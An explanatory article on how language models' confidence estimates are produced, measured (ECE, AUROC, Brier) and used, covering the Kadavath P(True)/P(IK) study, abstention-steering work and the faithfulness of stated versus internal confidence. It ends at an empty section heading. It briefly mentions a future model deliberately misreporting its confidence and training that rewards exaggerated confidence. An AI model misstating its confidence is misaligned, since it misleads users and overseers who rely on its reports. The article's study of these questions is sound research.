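# How language models' confidence estimates are used: honesty, hallucination detection, expert routing, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

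## What a confidence estimate is and how it is tested

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers and developers want each answer to come with a confidence estimate, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0.8, the estimated chance that Canberra is right is 80%.

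A program can act on such a number, for example by showing an answer at 0.95, holding back one at 0.3 and getting a second opinion on anything in between. *Confidence as Control*, a survey of such systems by Li, Zhou and colleagues, describes a chain in which a score is attached to some unit (an answer, a claim, a step of reasoning) and a rule uses the score to choose an action. The survey uses "confidence" for nearly any score that feeds such a rule, including grades from a separate judging model. The narrower meaning, a probability of being correct, has the advantage that anyone can test it by collecting many answers, marking them right or wrong, and comparing the marks with the probabilities.

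### Where the number comes from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens. The program running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

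The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes directly from these probabilities. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 0.68. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each get only 0.36, even though each token was highly probable. Many researchers therefore use a length-adjusted average or the probability of the least likely token instead.

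An answer's length is easier to correct for than its wording. Token probabilities measure how likely a particular string of words is, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model that is certain the answer is Washington still divides its probability between the two wordings. One way around this is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it assigns to the token "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, the probabilities of the final tokens also depend on that reasoning, so an early mistake in a calculation can still lead to a wrong total with a probability close to 1.

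A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in its reply, either in words ("most probably") or as a figure ("85%"). This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. It uses a few extra tokens. But the model generates "85%" as it does any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes the figure match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer. Geng and colleagues report that researchers have found mismatches between the two.

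Confidence can also be estimated from agreement among samples, without asking the model to report it. If a model is asked the same question ten times and eight replies name Canberra, the estimate for Canberra is 0.8. Free-text answers require a rule for when two replies count as the same. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the replies differ in meaning, provides such a rule. Agreement can't expose an error that the model makes every time. For example, a widespread misconception in the training text can produce ten identical wrong replies.

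The remaining source of confidence estimates is a trained classifier. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) whether an answer is correct. Some classifiers use only the question and make their prediction before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues call one such prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". All of these classifiers must be trained on answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and their predictions may be less accurate on kinds of question they weren't trained on.

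| Source of the estimate | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, including P(True) | Token probabilities | Almost none; one short extra query for P(True) |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | One full reply per sample |
| Classifier or probe on activations | Activations, plus marked answers | Training once, then little |

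### What commercial interfaces expose

Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own hardware has all of this. Customers paying to use a company's model over the internet get only what the company's interface returns, and these interfaces have been giving less access to token probabilities (which developers call "logprobs" because the interfaces report them as logarithms).

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, does not return token probabilities (logprobs), according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires developers to remove any request for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that those three can still return token probabilities with reasoning switched off. The changelog's November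 17 entry for the newer GPT-6.2 models does not mention logprobs. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The thread's original poster was looking for another way to score confidence.

Google, by contrast, announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) that Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, would show the log probability (logprob) of each chosen token and of its most likely alternatives. Developers have since reported losing the feature on newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting no logprobs from either model in the title, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer quotes an error message that the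 model does not support logprobs, returned by a request that had worked until that day. These user reports do not establish whether Google intends the change to last.

The evidence for Anthropic's Claude models covers only the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the logprobs field in the response as always empty, and a more recent Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists requests for logprobs as ignored.

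On several of the strongest commercial models, then, developers have only stated confidence and repeated sampling. Sampling is also more limited than before. OpenAI has removed the temperature setting along with logprobs, according to its guide. Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects temperatures below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and it returns one reply per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Geng and colleagues describe a workaround in which an open model answers the same question and its token probabilities are used in place of the closed model's. This works only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

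### Calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.5, and two of those are correct. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, but they are enough to show what each measure detects.

Confidence estimates are calibrated when, among all answers with confidence q, a share q is correct. Here the model is overconfident at both levels, since 60% of the answers it gave 90% confidence are correct, and 40% of those it gave 50%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The gaps here are 0.3 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 ×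 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Geng and colleagues point out. If four of the five answers at 0.5 had been correct, both bins would have a gap of 0.3 and the ECE would be 0.30. With a single bin for all ten answers, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.7 and the ECE would be zero, because overconfidence in one half would cancel underconfidence in the other. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while other papers divide the confidence scale into equal widths, so the resulting figures are not strictly comparable.

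A gap between confidence and accuracy can also arise by chance. A perfectly calibrated model would still get three or fewer right out of five answers given at 0.9 confidence about 8% of the time, so even a gap of 0.3 in so small a bin is weak evidence of miscalibration by itself. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may be far too confident on law.

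### Ranking

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, while confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average.

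Five of the ten answers are correct and five are wrong, which gives 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 9 pairs the correct answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5. In 12 the two are tied, and each tie counts as half, so they add 6. In the other 4 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60, a little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

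The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so changing the numbers without changing their order leaves it the same. If every 0.9 becomes 0.6 and every 0.5 becomes 0.4, each number equals the accuracy of its group. The ECE falls from 0.20 to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.60 because the new numbers give no more information about which of the ten answers are wrong. This kind of repair is common and easy, provided the new labels are fitted on one set of marked answers and tested on another. Here the same ten answers were used for both, which guarantees an ECE of zero. A low ECE is weak evidence that an estimate is useful. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero, since half of them are correct, but its estimates could not distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

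### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, each correct answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01, each wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and each answer at 0.5 contributes 0.25 whether it is correct or not. The total for the ten answers is 2.90, so the score is 0.29.

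| | Original numbers | Relabelled 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The original confidence estimates score worse than a constant 0.5, even though, unlike the constant, they carry some information. Overconfidence worsens their score by 0.05, while their ranking improves it by only 0.01.

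The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Let p be the true chance that an answer is correct and q the number reported. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest at q = p. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for a report of 0.6 and 0.33 for a report of 0.9.

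Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring. When the true chance is 0.6, an accurate report gets an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 1 gets only 0.40, so exaggerating gives a better score. This is a nuisance when measuring a finished model, but much more serious when developers train a model on the score, because training then pushes the model towards the exaggerated report.

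### Acting on a threshold

The simplest way to use a confidence estimate is to pick a cut-off, act on the answers above it and do something else with the rest. If the model abstains (declines to answer) on the rest, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. In the example, answering only the questions with 0.9 confidence gives 60% accuracy at 50% coverage, compared with 50% accuracy for answering everything. A perfect ranking would have reached 100% accuracy at the same coverage. Moving the cut-off trades coverage against selective accuracy, and researchers often plot the whole curve because a single point can make a method look better than it is.

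The best cut-off depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c, which is above zero when p exceeds c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the cut-off is 0.75.

Calibration affects the score here, even though it doesn't affect the AUROC. With the original numbers, a program that applies the 0.75 rule answers the five questions at 0.9, gets three right and two wrong, and scores 3 − 6 = −3 points. With the relabelled numbers, nothing reaches 0.75, so the program abstains on every question and scores zero. The AUROC is the same in both cases because the ranking is the same. If the rule had been to answer the more confident half of the questions, whatever their numbers, relabelling would not have changed the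 score.

### Five decisions that use the number

Researchers judge a model's honesty partly by comparing the confidence it states with its internal confidence, which they compute from its probabilities, samples or activations. This comparison does not depend on accuracy, so a model whose stated and internal confidence are both 0.9 reports its confidence faithfully even if it is right only 60% of the time.

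Detectors flag answers with low confidence as likely hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Detection depends mainly on how well the scores rank hallucinations below other answers, because a developer can set the cut-off by trial on labelled examples without treating the score as a probability.

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the questions on which it has low confidence go to a more expensive model or a person. If the budget allows for passing on a fixed share of questions, say one in five, the confidence estimates only need to rank the questions by how likely the first model is to be wrong. An operator who has to weigh the price of help against the harm of an error needs calibrated probabilities. Neither good ranking nor good calibration shows whether the second model would do better, and passing on a question that neither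 model can answer wastes money.

Rejection sampling draws several answers to the same question and discards those with low confidence. It needs an estimate that ranks correct answers above wrong ones within each question. An ordinary AUROC pools answers from all questions, so it can miss whether the estimate does this. For example, an estimate might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy question, all of them correct, and 0.3 to every answer to a hard question, some correct and some wrong. Its AUROC over both questions can be high, but the estimate can't help choose among the answers to the hard one.

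Developers also use confidence in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward. The reward can depend on how well the model's reported confidence matches the outcome. If a proper scoring rule is used to calculate it, exaggerating confidence does not increase the expected reward. Developers can also use the model's own confidence as the reward without checking the answer, but this can raise its confidence in wrong answers as readily as in right ones.

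## Anthropic's test of whether models know what they know

The names P(True) and P(IK) come from a 2022 experiment at Anthropic that later research on model confidence still builds on. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to eventually train honest AI systems. They reasoned that a system can't report its confidence faithfully unless it can recognise what it does and does not know, so they measured how well language models can do this.

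The researchers used four Anthropic models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Except in one side experiment, these models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. Today's chatbots go through much more training after that stage, so not all of the results apply to them.

### Multiple-choice questions

The first test labeled the possible answers with letters. One prompt contained the question of who was the first president of the United States, followed by the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and ended with "Answer:". The probability the model assigns to the letter B is its confidence in Washington.

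In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on the exam-style questions of MMLU. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model could be bad at a task and still have realistic confidence on it.

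The lettered format helps because each option is a single token, so the same answer can't be worded in several ways. Calibration got worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer in full. A list of options also makes the job easier because the model only has to weigh them against each other. The researchers tested whether it could judge each option on its own merits by replacing the last one with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration also got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. Good calibration on an ordinary multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when the right answer may be missing from the list.

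### P(True): judging its own answers

The researchers then had the models produce their own answers on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Lambada (passages with a missing word), arithmetic problems, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (short Python programs checked by tests). A model first generated an answer at a temperature of 1. In a second prompt, the researchers asked it to judge that answer, again by choosing a lettered option, (A) True or (B) False. P(True) was the probability the model assigned to the letter A.

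With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved the AUROC much less. So the models could already rank their answers, and the examples mainly taught them what the numbers should be. The examples came from the same task as the test questions, so anyone using the method needs some marked answers from their own task.

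Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

Showing the model several of its own answers before asking whether one was correct improved P(True) significantly on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where an answer is a whole worked solution or program. In one example, the prompt asks who the third president was and lists five "brainstormed ideas" from the model: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The model can see that Jefferson came up twice when the prompt then asks whether James Monroe is correct.

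To test whether P(True) was useful in practice, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were substantially more accurate than the full set of answers, and the gap widened as models grew. They took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The Brier scores are harder to compare across model sizes because the small models got almost everything wrong on GSM8K and HumanEval. A model that is almost always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

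They also tried sampling 200 answers and measuring how spread out the answers were, which needs no self-evaluation. On HumanEval this worked less well for larger models, because those models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

None of these methods can separate what is true from what people generally say is true, because the models learned from human writing. Kadavath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, along with the possibility of a future system deliberately misreporting its confidence.

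### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

The model estimates P(IK) from the question alone, without the proposed answer that P(True) requires. To produce this estimate, the researchers added a small extra output, called a value head, to the model. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which pushes the prediction towards two thirds. They trained the whole model along with the new output, and read the prediction at the last token of the question.

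It is slightly odd to define knowing as the share of samples that are correct. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers in that range at random and be right about 75% of the time.

P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions held back from training. The harder test used a kind of question the classifier had never seen. The table gives results for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained on trivia alone and one on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and a further set of Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

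| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only classifier separated easy questions from hard ones even better in arithmetic than in trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because it assigned the wrong probabilities. On Lambada it gave low scores to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. This is probably because training on trivia teaches the classifier which trivia questions the model tends to get right, but not how high to score a fill-in-the-blank passage.

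Training on all four tasks largely fixed the arithmetic, Lambada and Python results, but those tasks were no longer new to the classifier. On GSM8K, which was still new, the broader training improved the ranking but left the classifier overconfident, whereas the trivia-only classifier had been mostly underconfident. A developer who applies such a classifier to a new task therefore can't count on knowing whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

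P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on bare questions. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Faulty solutions also raised it, though by less, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

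### Does P(IK) describe the model or the question?

Some questions are easy for almost every model, so a classifier that had learned only how hard questions are in general would still get a good AUROC, even with no information about the particular model it belongs to. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern and ran two experiments to test it.

Anthropic took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, and trained a classifier for each to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The two models mostly got the same questions right, so the useful comparison is between the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on its own 650 questions and 0.408 on B's 826. Model B's averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each classifier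 gave higher scores to the questions that only its own model got right, but the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

The second experiment swapped the training data. If P(IK) draws on self-knowledge, a classifier that predicts model A's successes should work better when built from model A than from model B. For A's successes, the starting model made almost no difference (AUROC 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B). For B's successes, starting from B worked slightly better (0.8717, compared with 0.8460 from A). In these experiments, P(IK) appears to measure mostly how difficult a question is in general.

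Later work has strengthened the doubt that models have private knowledge of what they know. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Because Qwen might have known more of the answers, the researchers repeated the test with the answers hidden (the P(IK) setting) and again found little sign of private self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no special advantage in a model's reports about its own linguistic knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' predictions about themselves forecast a model's behaviour at least as well as its own self-predictions do.

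A model can also learn to recognise its limits without examining its own knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that models use one mechanism to detect whether they know an entity and separate mechanisms to retrieve facts about it. A model could decline questions about unfamiliar names using only the first mechanism.

How much this matters depends on the use. A general measure of difficulty can work well for flagging questions a model will probably get wrong. But choosing between two models requires information about how they differ, so routing experiments have to control for question difficulty.

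### Do models act on their confidence?

In all these experiments, the researchers extracted a confidence estimate and used it themselves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such a signal on their own when deciding whether to answer. The Google DeepMind team gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They also tested a Llama model, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

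In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers used the prompt to urge caution and warn the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

| Model | Accuracy when it must answer | Abstention rate when allowed | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
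|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |

Each model's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of each of the other factors: question difficulty, how easily a search found relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by GPT-4o's average success rate over 20 runs of each question with the options shuffled, so its abstentions followed its confidence on the particular occasion more closely than how often it usually answered correctly.

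The abstention rates are a poor measure of how much a model knows. DeepSeek was the most accurate of the four and abstained the most, while Gemma was the least accurate and abstained the least. Abstaining also did not improve accuracy much. GPT-4o skipped more than half the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7%. It had answered well over half correctly in the first phase, so a perfect ranking of the questions would have let it answer just as many without a mistake.

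The third phase tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. It used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers steered Gemma because the method requires access to a model's internals. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. To get the vector, they subtracted the average activations for the weak-preference questions from those for the strong-preference ones. Adding this vector should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make the model act less confident. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

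Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is less certain than the overall effect because their measure of confidence subtracts the probability of the abstention option, both when they build the vector and when they divide up its effect. Some of what they count as confidence could therefore be just an inclination to choose that option.

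The fourth phase gave the models thresholds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, and told them to abstain when their confidence fell below the threshold. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. A model with 80% confidence should answer at any threshold up to 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at about 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma had barely responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. For GPT-4o, each extra 10 points of threshold raised accuracy on the answered questions by only about one point.

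This extends the 2022 work with evidence that models act on an internal confidence signal without special training. The evidence comes from single-token answers with no written reasoning, and the steering results come from one model. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention, even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration after further training

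The side experiment in the 2022 study tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. These models looked badly overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues had expected miscalibration, because this training tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by the same temperature, 2.5, before applying the softmax largely corrected the problem on three different tests. For example, this changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options to 0.76 and 0.24. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no such adjustment could undo.

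Temperature scaling still worked for the four models in the 2026 study, but it took higher temperatures. The raw probabilities had an ECE between 0.24 and 0.39. After Kumaran and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 1,000 separate questions, the ECE fell to between 0.03 and 0.11. The models needed different temperatures: 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen, 5.1 for Gemma and 29.3 for DeepSeek. Ranking remained mediocre, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.75 on the test questions. The paper's main text reports a much higher AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o where it describes fitting the temperature.

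Temperature scaling needs token probabilities, which several of the newest commercial models no longer return, so tests of those models rely on stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser would have, although two had better Brier scores than the human tester. Larger model size and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

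*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a different effect of reasoning. It tested five frontier models on prediction-market questions about events after their training data ended. All five were overconfident, only one beat a forecast from base rates, and calibration was worse for a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. The results may differ because the questions did. Extra reasoning can help a model check a fact it partly remembers, but when the model could not have read about an event, reasoning may only produce more arguments for its first guess.

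## Does a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence?

Tests such as *ConfidenceBench* compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A model can do badly because its internal confidence is wrong, even if it reports that confidence accurately, or because its internal confidence is reasonable but it states a different number. Only the second is a failure of honesty, and answers and stated confidence alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

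### Truth, calibration and faithfulness

An answer is true if it fits the facts. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, and faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. Any one of truth, calibration and faithfulness can be missing when the other two are present, as in the case of three imaginary models that each answer ten questions.

| | Correct answers | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | What fails |
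|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Truth, for three answers |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Calibration |
| Model C | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Faithfulness |

Model A gives three false answers, but its stated confidence accurately reflects its internal uncertainty. Model B is underconfident, and its stated confidence matches its low internal confidence. Model C has perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence is higher than its internal confidence. An evaluation that treats every false answer as dishonest would fail A and pass C.

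*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) calls a model honest if it can put everything it represents internally into words without misrepresenting any of it. The paper points out that a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily honest, because it could copy the confidence of a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

Their experiment used arithmetic partly to rule out such copying, since the sums that are hard for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, differ from those that are hard for people. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if it got 19% of one type right, every example of that type was labelled 19%. The training questions were mostly addition and subtraction.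 The test questions either had several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", or involved multiplication and division.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, several correct answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
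| Same number for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on the questions with several correct answers, although it was still too low. These questions were much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than giving the same number for every question.

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 was expressing uncertainty it already had. A formula based on surface features, such as the number of digits, predicted its accuracy less well than its stated confidence did. Fifty examples in the prompt also worked almost as well as the full training, and are probably too few to teach a new skill. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they also acknowledge that the training labels could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model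 that learned such labels perfectly would be calibrated for each type of question, but would understate its internal confidence whenever it was surer of a particular answer than of that type in general.

### How researchers score the gap

To measure faithfulness, researchers split a response into statements and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the confidence the statement expresses. If the model doesn't give a figure, another language model rates how certain the wording sounds, which these papers call decisiveness. The second is the model's internal confidence, often estimated as the share of repeated samples that agree with the statement. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers.

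Suppose a model writes that Canberra is definitely the capital of Australia and that it probably has about 450,000 residents. The judge rates the first statement 1.0 and the second 0.6. All ten samples agree with the first statement, but only three agree with the second. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, so the response scores 0.85.

A plain average over many responses can overstate how well a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence. A model whose internal confidence is nearly always around 0.95 can score about 0.95 just by always sounding certain. A measure called cMFG therefore groups responses by internal confidence and gives each level equal weight. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), this controls for differences in how models' confidence is distributed.

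The scores are still easy to misread, because a model can score above 0.5 without conveying any information about its confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for expressed confidence that is random or constant, which is correct for a model that always sounds fully certain. But a model that always expressed a confidence of 0.5 would have an average gap of 0.25, and so score 0.75, if its internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

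Papers also define "faithful" differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls expressed confidence faithful when it is close to the actual outcome. By that definition, model C would be faithful.

### Reasoning models

Large reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored these steps one by one in seven models, on mathematics, science, law and other hard questions. They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

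- DeepConf uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.
- RCC combines token probabilities with the network's activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps.
- The sampling method restarts the model ten times just before a step and counts how many continuations are consistent with that step.

Gani and colleagues used a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of internal confidence a model shows. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.78 when internal confidence was measured with DeepConf, 0.77 with RCC and 0.66 with sampling. QwQ-32B, a larger model, averaged 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67. These scores are weak evidence of whether the wording follows the confidence, even though they look moderately good. For whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated with DeepConf at 0.63 and with sampling at only 0.10. DeepConf is not a probability, so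 Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1 to put it on the same scale as decisiveness. The size of the gap between the two depends partly on that choice.

On HLE, a set of expert-level questions, the DeepSeek model got only 6% right, but its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68. Its average internal confidence was also high, between 0.65 and 0.73 on all three estimates, so the model seems to have been overconfident internally as well as in what it wrote.

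To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared ordinary versions of two small models with versions trained on worked reasoning. The table shows results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using RCC as the internal estimate.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
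| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less certain, while their internal confidence rose slightly. They had picked up the hesitant, self-questioning style of the reasoning they were trained on. Whether this counts as misreporting is debatable. The measure counts a phrase like "Wait, let me check that" as a report of low confidence in the answer, but in the middle of a calculation it is part of working through the problem, and a reader may not take it as doubt about the answer.

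Prompts that ask for more faithful language helped ordinary models in earlier work, but in the reasoning models they raised accuracy and barely changed faithfulness.

### Stated scores in 30 models

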